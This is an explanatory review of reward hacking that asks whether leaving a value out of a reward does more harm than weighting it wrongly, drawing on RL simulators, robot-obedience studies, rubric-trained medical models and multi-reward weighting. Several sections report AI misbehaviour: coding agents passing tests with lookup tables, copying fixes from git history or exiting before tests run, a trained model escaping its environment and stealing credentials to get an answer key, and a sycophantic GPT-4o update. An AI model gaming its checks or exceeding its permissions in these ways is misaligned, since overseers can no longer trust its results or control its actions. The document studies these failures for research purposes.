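Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused three of the simulators in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *base policy*, such as one that imitates human drivers, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under this policy. They call it reward hacking if optimising such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does.

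The researchers also reversed the glucose task, making health the true reward and giving priority to money in the proxy. They added two other tasks. In one, taken from an older set of small test worlds, a robot should water tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. In the other, they trained a language model on a learned reward.

The table leaves out the language model because the researchers did not train it on the true reward. It gives the median true rewards for the other four tasks, with traffic and glucose in thousands. We calculated the last column by dividing the loss from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the true reward, both measured from the base policy.

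| Task | Fault in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Loss ÷ possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 | 41 |
| Glucose | Priority to money over health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 | 18 |
| COVID | Political cost omitted | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | 1.8 |
| Tomatoes | Sprinkler makes plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 | 1.3 |

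Leaving out political cost, the clearest omission, did far less damage on this scale than using speed in place of commute time. I wouldn't read much into the ranking, because the four tasks have different limits on how bad the outcome can get. For example, a stuck car's commute can grow for as long as the simulation runs.

None of these four proxies is a plain misweighting. Researchers who study how to prevent reward hacking pick proxies that produce it, and most of Pan and colleagues' misweightings did not produce it. As a result, the later experiments add much evidence about missing and badly measured values but almost none about wrong weights.

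Laidlaw and colleagues then penalised agents for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. With the best version of the penalty for each task, agents achieved 84% of the possible gain in the traffic task and 86% in the glucose task, but only 21% in the COVID task. In the COVID task, the penalty prevented the harm from omitting the political cost but recovered little of the benefit.

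Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents against the worst true reward that would still have a given correlation with the proxy. In one version, that reward can be anything that fits the correlation, so it may include values nobody listed. Another version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that only the weights are uncertain, which rules out omitted values. Both versions had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which is partly to be expected because they were trained for the worst case.

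Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, kept the faulty proxy and added a correction learned from comparisons between pairs of runs. On the four task types in the table, the repaired rewards produced agents that beat the reference policy. This suggests a designer can repair an omission without naming the missing value, provided the judges who compare the runs respond to it.

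The judges in these experiments were simulated, and their preferences came from the true reward with some random noise, so they could make mistakes but could not leave out political cost, as a person might. In the glucose task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse again.

### Robots that lack a feature

The proxies so far had fixed weights. In an earlier simulation, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns the weights from its owner's orders. At each step the owner orders one of ten actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. An action's value is a weighted sum of ten features, and only the owner knows the weights. The owner makes mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to

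e^(value ÷ β)

where a larger β means more careless orders. The robot finds the weights that make the past orders most likely, then takes the action that scores highest under those weights.

A robot with the right features eventually does better than it would by following every order, because it learns what its owner wants and can correct mistaken orders. Extra, irrelevant features don't prevent this, since the robot learns to give them no weight. A robot with missing features can do worse than one that simply obeys. It also disobeys too often, because an order that makes sense only when a missing feature is considered looks like a mistake.

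Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions that score −1, 0 and 1 on both features the robot knows. Whatever the weights, one of the extreme actions scores at least as well as the middle one. If the owner orders the middle action because of some third feature, no weights on the known features can make that action the single best choice. The order therefore fails the reweighting test, and more orders of the same kind won't change that.

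By contrast, misjudging the owner's carelessness turned out to be harmless. It throws off every weight the robot estimates by the same factor, so the ratios between weights stay the same, and so do the robot's choices.

Milli and colleagues conclude that "erring on the side of extra features is far better" than having too few. This is good evidence that a missing value is worse than a wrong initial weight for a system that keeps learning, because more data can correct the weight but can't add the feature. It doesn't show that omission is worse than a wrong weight that nobody corrects. The simulation may also exaggerate the harm from omission, because its features were random and independent, so the robot couldn't use one to estimate another that was missing. In a real delivery company, the robot might be able to partly predict crashes from road type.

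Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect a missing feature. A robot that learns in this way should nearly always agree with its owner's first order, so frequent disagreement suggests that a feature is missing. A robot that obeyed the first ten orders while checking for such disagreement did better when features were missing and no worse when they weren't.

### How far apart are two rewards?

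*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a way to compare proxies without first classifying their errors. Karwowski and colleagues treat a reward as a vector with one coordinate for each action in each state. They remove the part that doesn't affect how policies rank, then measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward. An angle of zero means both rank every policy in the same order.

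To test whether the angle matters, they built small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each world they drew two random rewards, took one as the true reward and blended in more and more of the other to make a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes falls of any size but excludes cases where the true reward levelled off at a poor result without falling.

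Their explanation represents everything a policy can achieve as a solid with flat faces. An optimiser that starts inside the solid moves in the direction of the proxy, and if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it can only move along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. A smaller angle makes this less likely. Stronger optimisation takes the optimiser to more faces, and each change of direction brings a new risk that the true reward will fall.

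The angle depends on how much the error changes the whole reward, whether a weight is wrong or missing. If the values correspond to perpendicular arrows of equal length, the angle is the same as in the employment contract, where omitting one of four equal tasks counted the same as tripling the weight on one. By this measure, omission doesn't need a separate category, and a large enough weighting error is more dangerous than an omission.

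That prediction rests on experiments that blend in a random reward, which disturbs the whole reward at once, whereas a designer who forgets one value may get the others right. The angle predicts the likelihood of a fall better than it predicts how bad the worst fall could be. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* identifies two conditions under which even a slight reward for a useful intermediate state can do severe harm: the agent can't often visit highly rewarding states, and it can often visit states that are valuable for what they lead to but give well below average reward themselves.

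## What do language models do with qualities their reward leaves out?

Language models often get worse at qualities that their reward omits. In the best-documented case, a model learned to write thorough medical answers at the expense of accuracy, relevance and brevity. In other experiments, training left an omitted quality intact, which suggests that such qualities decline mainly when a model can score higher by giving them up.

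### Where the omission enters

Developers usually start from a model that can already answer questions, score several of its answers to each one, and make the high-scoring kinds more likely. Wang and colleagues write the standard objective for training on human feedback, including the penalty for drifting, as

average reward − β × D(new model ‖ starting model)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here measuring how far the model's answers have moved from the ones it would have given at the start. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, but some developers set β to zero.

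A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, so it misses whatever they overlooked, such as an error that only a specialist would notice.

The rubric a judge model uses to grade answers can also have gaps. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. They distinguish this from an underspecified criterion, such as one that asks for a concept's definition so loosely that a wrong definition passes. The first rubric omits a value, while the underspecified criterion includes the value but measures it badly.

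Automatic checks compare a model's final answer with the known solution, or run its program to see whether it passes tests. Wang and colleagues point out that these checks don't assess how the model reached its answer, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same score as a sound derivation.

### The model that learned to add things

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from the data company Scale AI, tries to separate bad judging from an incomplete rubric. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was a weak model, GPT-4o-mini, in half the runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in the other half. The researchers used a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) only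 to check the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

To find judging errors, the researchers had the training judge and the panel of three models apply the same rubric to the same answers, so any gap between their scores must come from the judging. To find faults in the rubric, they asked the panel models which of two answers was better, once with the rubric and once without it.

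The first comparison showed substantial measurement error. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the model had newly satisfied according to its judge were rejected by all three panel members. Under the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way.

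The second comparison is more relevant to omission. After medical training under the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. The three judges on the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
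| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the factual correctness scale, a score of 5 means one or two wrong claims and a 3 means three or four. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. The researchers sorted the 12,956 criteria in 500 rubrics and found that 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a symptom, a specific fact or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to things it should avoid, including 3.6% for checking that its statements were true. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in a good answer much more easily than all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports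 that models in other settings also pad their answers with filler to satisfy criteria for completeness.

### Was it really an omission?

Conciseness fell furthest and is the clearest omission. None of the study's seven main categories of criteria is about length, though some individual rubrics may mention it.

Factual correctness is a mixed case, because the rubrics did give it some weight. They averaged about 26 criteria each, so its 3.6% share is worth roughly one criterion per question. Suppose an extra paragraph satisfies two more criteria but contains a false claim. The answer gains 2/26 of the marks and loses at most 1/26. The gain can outweigh the loss because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, criteria in a weighted sum compensate for one another. Tripling the weight on correctness would make the extra paragraph lower the score, so this much of the problem is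 a weighting error.

But a typical correctness criterion is all or nothing, requiring that the answer contain no medically incorrect statements. Once an answer fails it, more false claims don't lower the score, whatever the criterion's weight. The original model met only 36% of the correctness criteria, by weight. So for many answers, the rubric worked as if it had left accuracy out, unless the model could eliminate every error.

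The trained model may have lost accuracy mainly by writing more, and its individual claims may have been no less reliable than before. The researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more of the "contains" criteria had more claims and more false claims, but the share of claims that were false did not rise.

### What a stronger judge did and did not change

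Quality fell much less under the strong judge. In a comparison of all four runs, which used slightly different ratings from those in the table, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even a perfect judge could not have scored a quality that was missing from its list, and in every run the trained model did better than the original on completeness and worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. In the best run, on science questions with the strong judge, it still won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

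These results have weaknesses. When the panel judged without a rubric, it had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to mark a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These instructions are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the original model, so the 78.4% depends partly on them. The researchers checked the panel's use of rubrics against medical and science experts, but only models made the overall comparisons of answers. The researchers also trained only one model per configuration.

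The trained model trailed the original by less on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its overall rating there was 4.41, against 4.64 for the original. The paper links the weaker effects to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but these can't explain the ratings, because the model was trained on the old rubrics and the judges rated its answers without seeing any rubrics. A likelier reason is that its answers to these questions grew only two thirds longer, while its answers elsewhere nearly tripled in length.

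### Passing the tests without solving the problem

A program can pass its tests without working correctly, and recent studies have found leading coding models exploiting this. The problem therefore affects coding too, although coding looks safer than medicine because a computer can run the code.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found cheating in all three of the commercial coding agents it examined, even on problems with clear instructions, and far more on ambiguous ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable and more recent ones cheated less, but the paper warns that the behaviour may have moved to harder tasks instead of disappearing. A November 2026 study, *Coding or Cheating?*, is consistent with that warning. It found that leading models tended to obtain the answer instead of working it out when problems were at the edge of what current models can do. Some searched the hidden storage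 of git, the system that records a project's history, for the official fix. Because the researchers chose such hard problems, the findings don't show how often models cheat in everyday work.

*SpecBench* (2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks, from small data parsers to operating system kernels. The agents passed the visible tests of individual features, but the features often failed to work together. Some agents stored the expected test results in a lookup table instead of writing the real program.

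These cases look alike but involve different errors. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts lists and tests it on ten lists. A lookup table with the ten answers passes. This is measurement error, because the developer included correct sorting in the objective but measured it with too few examples. Testing the function on ten more lists that the model has never seen would expose the error.

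If a model copies the official fix from the project's history, its code sorts every list correctly, so more tests wouldn't reveal the copying. If the person setting the task wanted the model to work out the answer itself, the tests omitted that value. Someone measuring the model's ability cares mainly about that value, but many employers wouldn't care about it at all and would be glad to have a working fix.

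When features work alone but fail together, the reward has also omitted a value. An agent can improve each feature without improving how the features share data, so under the rule for dividing up values, working together counts as a separate value. This omission is simple to fix, because a test of the whole program adds the missing value. Reweighting the existing tests would not help in any of the three cases.

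### Does learning to cheat spread?

The theory of omission predicts that a value left out of the reward falls because lowering it frees resources that can raise the score. However, some researchers have reported that a model that learns to cheat on tests also starts to misbehave where it has nothing to gain.

According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the AI company Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its models had learned to hack the rewards in its own coding environments and then behaved badly on unrelated tests. Golechha and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the finding with four open models. They used hard programming problems and left three ways to cheat, such as making the program exit with a success code before the tests could run. The models were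 rewarded for passing the tests and, to a lesser extent, for laying out their reasoning in the right format.

In one version, the instructions described the tricks and asked the models not to use them, but all four models learned to cheat under most of the settings tried. In another, the researchers taught the models about the tricks beforehand through about 70,000 invented articles and papers, and two of the four then learned to cheat.

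Wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The highest rate came from a run that accidentally combined the two versions. A 7-billion-parameter model misbehaved 71% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague but between 2% and 4.4% on three others. In two models, exposure to the invented documents increased misbehaviour before reward training began. These experiments show that the effect exists outside Anthropic, but not that it is general.

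A later Anthropic experiment came closer to what the theory predicts. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. The trained model appeared well behaved where there was no obvious grader to satisfy. The rewards it had learned from gave no credit for avoiding the harm it caused in pursuit of a score. OpenAI has also reported that several of its most advanced models, partway through training, reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward.

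This is good evidence that leaving a quality out of the reward can damage more than that quality. It doesn't help much in judging whether omission is worse than misweighting. The tricks in the British experiment worked by corrupting the measurement, and the reward contained no penalty for cheating, so there was no weight to vary. A model might learn the same habits from a reward that penalises cheating too lightly.

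### Did training just move the model too far?

The medical results are evidence against the idea that omitted qualities decay only because training on any reward moves a model far from its starting point. Such general decay should have hurt completeness too, but completeness improved. The training also included a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A better test keeps the training method fixed and changes the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, came close to this with *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They trained two copies of one model to answer questions, with no penalty for drifting. One copy earned a point for each correct answer and nothing for calibration. The other earned

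correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 points. If it states 60%, it can expect 0.36, the most available for that answer. The first copy earns 0.6 on average whatever confidence it states.

| | Original model | Calibration left out | Calibration included |
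|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, trained task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Calibration error, other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

On other tasks, calibration got worse in the copy whose reward left it out and much better in the copy whose reward included it. Only the second copy was instructed to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this explains little of the gap. Giving the first copy the same instructions reduced its calibration error only from 0.46 to 0.39, while the second copy had an error of 0.26 even without the analysis.

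The copy trained with no calibration reward had a lower calibration error on the trained task than the original model, but apparently only because more of its answers were right. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. This comes to about 40% + 53% = 93% for the original model and 63% + 37% = 100% for the copy, so the copy seems to have claimed certainty about nearly everything. A developer who looked only at calibration error on this task would have thought it harmless to leave calibration out of the reward.

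*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) also compared four rewards for training models to forget a topic. Under one reward, the two smallest models refused almost every question. Under another, a rubric, models of all four sizes remained helpful on the broader subject. The training method was the same, so the difference came from the reward.

Drift seems to explain a little of the misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues trained control models in the same way but with the cheats disabled. Most of the models that cheated misbehaved more than their controls on two of the tests. But one control also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so the increase in its matching model is harder to attribute to cheating.

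A quality that the reward ignores can also survive training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a model to reason in Greek when asked a question in Greek. They then trained it further, without a drift penalty, on a reward for correct, properly formatted and finished answers. This reward gave no credit for the language of the reasoning, yet the model reasoned in Greek on 98.0% of the questions before this training and 98.2% after. The proportion of answers without the requested final line, which the reward did cover, fell from 24% to 2.5%. A control model that received random rewards barely changed on either measure. They ran each reward once, on only 2,000 questions, and longer training might have gradually removed the habit.

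*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found the opposite with other models. Training on correct answers shifted their reasoning towards the language that dominated their original training data, slightly for Chinese and Japanese but drastically for Thai and Ukrainian. One model kept reasoning in its target language on easier mathematics problems but switched when the researchers added harder ones. Measures that preserved the target language lost much of the gain in accuracy. This is the trade-off between competing tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. If reasoning in English helps a model solve hard problems, rewarding correct solutions discourages reasoning in Thai. The Greek model may have kept reasoning in Greek because switching would not have helped it solve its problems.

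## What do language models do when reward signals have the wrong weights?

Badly weighted rewards have led language models to flatter users and, in one experiment, to get worse at the quality researchers had weighted most heavily. Several of these cases also involve an omission. They also show that the weights a developer writes down often differ from those that take effect in training.

### The GPT-4o update

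On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

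According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chat models on several reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been restraining sycophancy.

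Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer gets the higher reward as long as the ratings have less than about 43% of the total weight. Above that, the flattering answer does, even though neither signal has changed. A reward like this passes the reweighting test, so on OpenAI's account the training error was a misweighting.

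The evidence for that account is weaker than it was for Facebook's angry reactions. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the rollback reversed all of these changes at once. OpenAI has published no experiment that varied only the weight on user ratings, so the diagnosis rests on the company's judgment.

The tests OpenAI required for launch also omitted sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The omission explains why OpenAI released the update despite the flattery, but it can't have caused the flattery, because launch tests don't train the model.

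OpenAI also misweighted the evidence when it decided to launch the model. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user results. Its planned fixes address both mistakes. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good.

### Where the goblins came from

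A year later, OpenAI traced a stranger habit to a spurious reward term. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose again with later models. The optional "Nerdy" personality, which instructed the model to be playful, produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. An average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response without that personality.

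OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problems, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The reward for playfulness contained a hidden preference for these words, whose weight nobody at OpenAI had chosen.

The habit of mentioning goblins then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without them. OpenAI also reused its models' answers as examples for later training, and it found many goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

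In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to Codex, its coding tool. Correcting the objective by setting a spurious term's weight to zero doesn't remove a habit the model has already learned.

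### Length bias and its overcorrection

Answer length is a more common spurious term. People who compare answers tend to choose slightly longer ones, an effect that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls consistent but modest. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself.

Recent reward models often have the opposite fault, a bias against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one of similar length, and then between the wrong answer and a padded version of the correct one, which averaged 477 words instead of 171. Padding shouldn't affect the choice, but it significantly affected all five models. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the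 correct answer once it was padded. Several newer ones were less likely to choose the correct answer after padding. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, which apparently made the weight on length negative.

Penalising length can also replace one problem with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every extra 100 tokens (word fragments). Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and got more open factual questions wrong. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Their explanation is that spurious features tend to occur together, so suppressing one pushes the optimiser towards another. Another possibility is that their reward model, one of the five in the mathematics test, already scored long answers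 too low, in which case the penalty made an existing error larger.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported enough evidence to tell whether the bias had disappeared or had only moved. Setting a spurious term's weight to zero therefore works reliably only if the designer knows about the other spurious terms and can remove them too.

### How easy points make up for a missed decision

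Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the person to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of six easier items, such as advising rest. An answer that includes the ambulance advice and two easier items earns 16 of the 28 points, while an answer with all six easier items but no ambulance advice earns 18. This looks like purely a weighting error, because tripling the weight on the ambulance advice raises the first answer's score to 36 and leaves the second at 18.

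But a third answer could include all seven items and not mention calling an ambulance until the ninth paragraph. The rubric gives no credit for being short or clear, so this answer would get full marks with any positive weights, and a short, clear answer could never beat it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 study, includes an example in which the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters.

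The study trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on weighted medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. *Coverage* is its score on detailed rubrics like the ones used in training. *Appropriateness* is its score on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the particular person. Training raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half, and the average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case.

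The study then changed one part of the training at a time. Each result for a trained model is an average over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
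| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups plus the added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Reweighting failed even though the change was large. It tripled the weights of the critical criteria, set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalised needless medical tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have risen from 13.5% to about 38% of the available points.

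Grouping the criteria worked better. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the chest pain rubric, grouping the ambulance criterion with two easy ones makes the group worth 16 points, so an answer that leaves out the ambulance can earn at most the other 12 points. More generally, meeting a criterion raises the model's expected score only to the extent that the model is likely to meet the rest of the group.

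An audit of the rewards before training showed the same change in incentives. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra item without discussing it raised an answer's score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria removed the gain from merely naming an item.

The study's full remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each list of criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a paragraph. It also adds a clause that cancels the group's points for a particular failure, such as delaying urgent care. For a question about pain after a car accident, it sorted 32 criteria into four groups, which covered recognizing an emergency, possible causes, the tests to expect and clear communication.

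*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the 28.1-point loss to the way the criteria are combined, but its own controls suggest that an omitted value also contributed. Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 points. Another control kept the weighted sum but added one criterion, which asked the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This recovered 8.2 points, almost as many as grouping, and making both changes helped most. The overall score may also correct both faults, since a judge who gives a single mark can take points off for things the list doesn't mention.

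None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. Training the model to imitate a published set of good answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it also lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it by almost nothing.

The size of the damage is less certain than its direction. The language model that judged appropriateness agreed with physicians slightly less often than physicians agreed with one another. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the measured loss was 8 points instead of 28. On a broader measure of appropriateness, training on weighted sums lowered scores in medicine, science and dialogue but raised them in creative and professional writing.

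### Tripling a weight can lower the score

The obvious way to get more of some quality is to raise its weight. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) tested this in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, using models that turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts. Software scored each chart from 0 to 1 for syntax (following the rules of the notation), readability, and faithfulness to a reference chart. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with equal weights, and then with one quality weighted three times as heavily as each of the others.

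| Weighting | Llama: syntax | Llama: readability | Llama: faithfulness | Qwen: syntax | Qwen: readability | Qwen: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |
| Syntax tripled | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 |
| Readability tripled | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 |
| Faithfulness tripled | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 |

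With Llama, tripling the weight on a quality always lowered the score for that quality. The worst case was syntax, where training led the model to produce a narrow range of similar, faulty charts. Tripling the weight on faithfulness left only 38 of Llama's 105 test charts valid, compared with 102 under equal weights, and the scores cover only the valid charts. With Qwen, tripling the weight on readability worked as intended, but tripling the weight on faithfulness raised readability even more than that and made the charts slightly less faithful.

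Rombach and colleagues suggest that all three qualities depend on the same chart, so a change that disrupts its structure can hurt all of them. This is more convincing than their other suggestion, that the training signal becomes mostly noise when one quality dominates the reward and the model's charts barely differ on it. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because if the charts barely differed on syntax, the extra weight would have had little effect on their relative rewards, and the other two scores would still have decided which charts scored higher overall.

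Chance may also have played a part. Two programs that computed the same equal-weight reward produced Llama models with syntax scores of 0.926 and 0.869. Without a preliminary round of training on example charts, Llama scored 0.664 with equal weights, almost the same as in the run with the syntax weight tripled. Training can evidently get stuck producing this poor style of chart under more than one weighting. The study tried no ratio milder than 3:1:1, so it gives little reason to avoid unequal weights in general, but it does give good reason not to assume that a higher weight will have its intended effect.

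### Why stated weights differ from effective ones

This is partly because training responds to differences between answers. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's total reward with the average for answers to the same prompt. If all those answers are equally polite, the weight on politeness makes no difference. If helpfulness scores typically differ by 2 points and safety scores by 0.1, equal weights give helpfulness twenty times as much influence as safety on which answers the model learns from.

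*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that a reward with high variance can dominate the others whatever the intended weights. This imbalance also affects how strongly GRPO adjusts the model overall. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one reward accounted for 91% of the total that GRPO uses to scale its adjustments.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) divides each reward by its own spread before adding them. In the example above, helpfulness and safety would then have equal influence on the ranking. But one point of safety would be worth twenty points of helpfulness, which may not be what the developer meant either. Each weight also now applies to a typical difference between the model's current answers, so as those answers become more alike on safety during training, each point of safety counts for more, even though the weights haven't changed.

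Correlation between rewards causes a further distortion. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that when rewards have the same spread, the total's covariance with reward k (how strongly the two move together) is

wₖ + Σ wⱼρⱼₖ

Here wₖ is the reward's own weight, and the sum runs over the other rewards, each with weight wⱼ and correlation ρⱼₖ with reward k. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, formatting has a weight of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8. The result is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24 for accuracy and 0.3 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1 for formatting. Accuracy has more than three times the weight of formatting, but the total follows the two rewards almost equally closely.

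In Olaleye and colleagues' experiments on models that call software tools, the effective weights pointed 9.6 degrees away from the stated ones with two rewards and 20.7 degrees away with four. By comparison, doubling one of four equal weights changes their direction by about 19 degrees. Whether the gap counts as an error depends on what the developer means by the weights. They note that correlation between rewards needs no correction if the developer values each point of formatting in its own right. Correcting for it can also backfire. In a mathematics task where accuracy and formatting were almost perfectly correlated, their correction gave formatting a negative effective weight, and the formatting score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

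Some rewards are also much easier to gain than others. If a small change to a model can raise its brevity score twenty times as much as its correctness score, giving brevity half the weight of correctness still makes the brevity gain ten times as rewarding. Lu and colleagues, whose method adjusts the weights during training, found that the weight on conciseness quickly settled at about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing.

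Liu and colleagues rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. One small model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness at first declined. With a larger model, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong answers to problems from AIME, a difficult competition, changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and it clearly rose only at 0.25.

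Changing the reward formula worked better than changing the weight. When the researchers gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on AIME under their method rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Once the easier length reward depended on correctness, the weight also became an effective control on length, and lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily loosened the limit.

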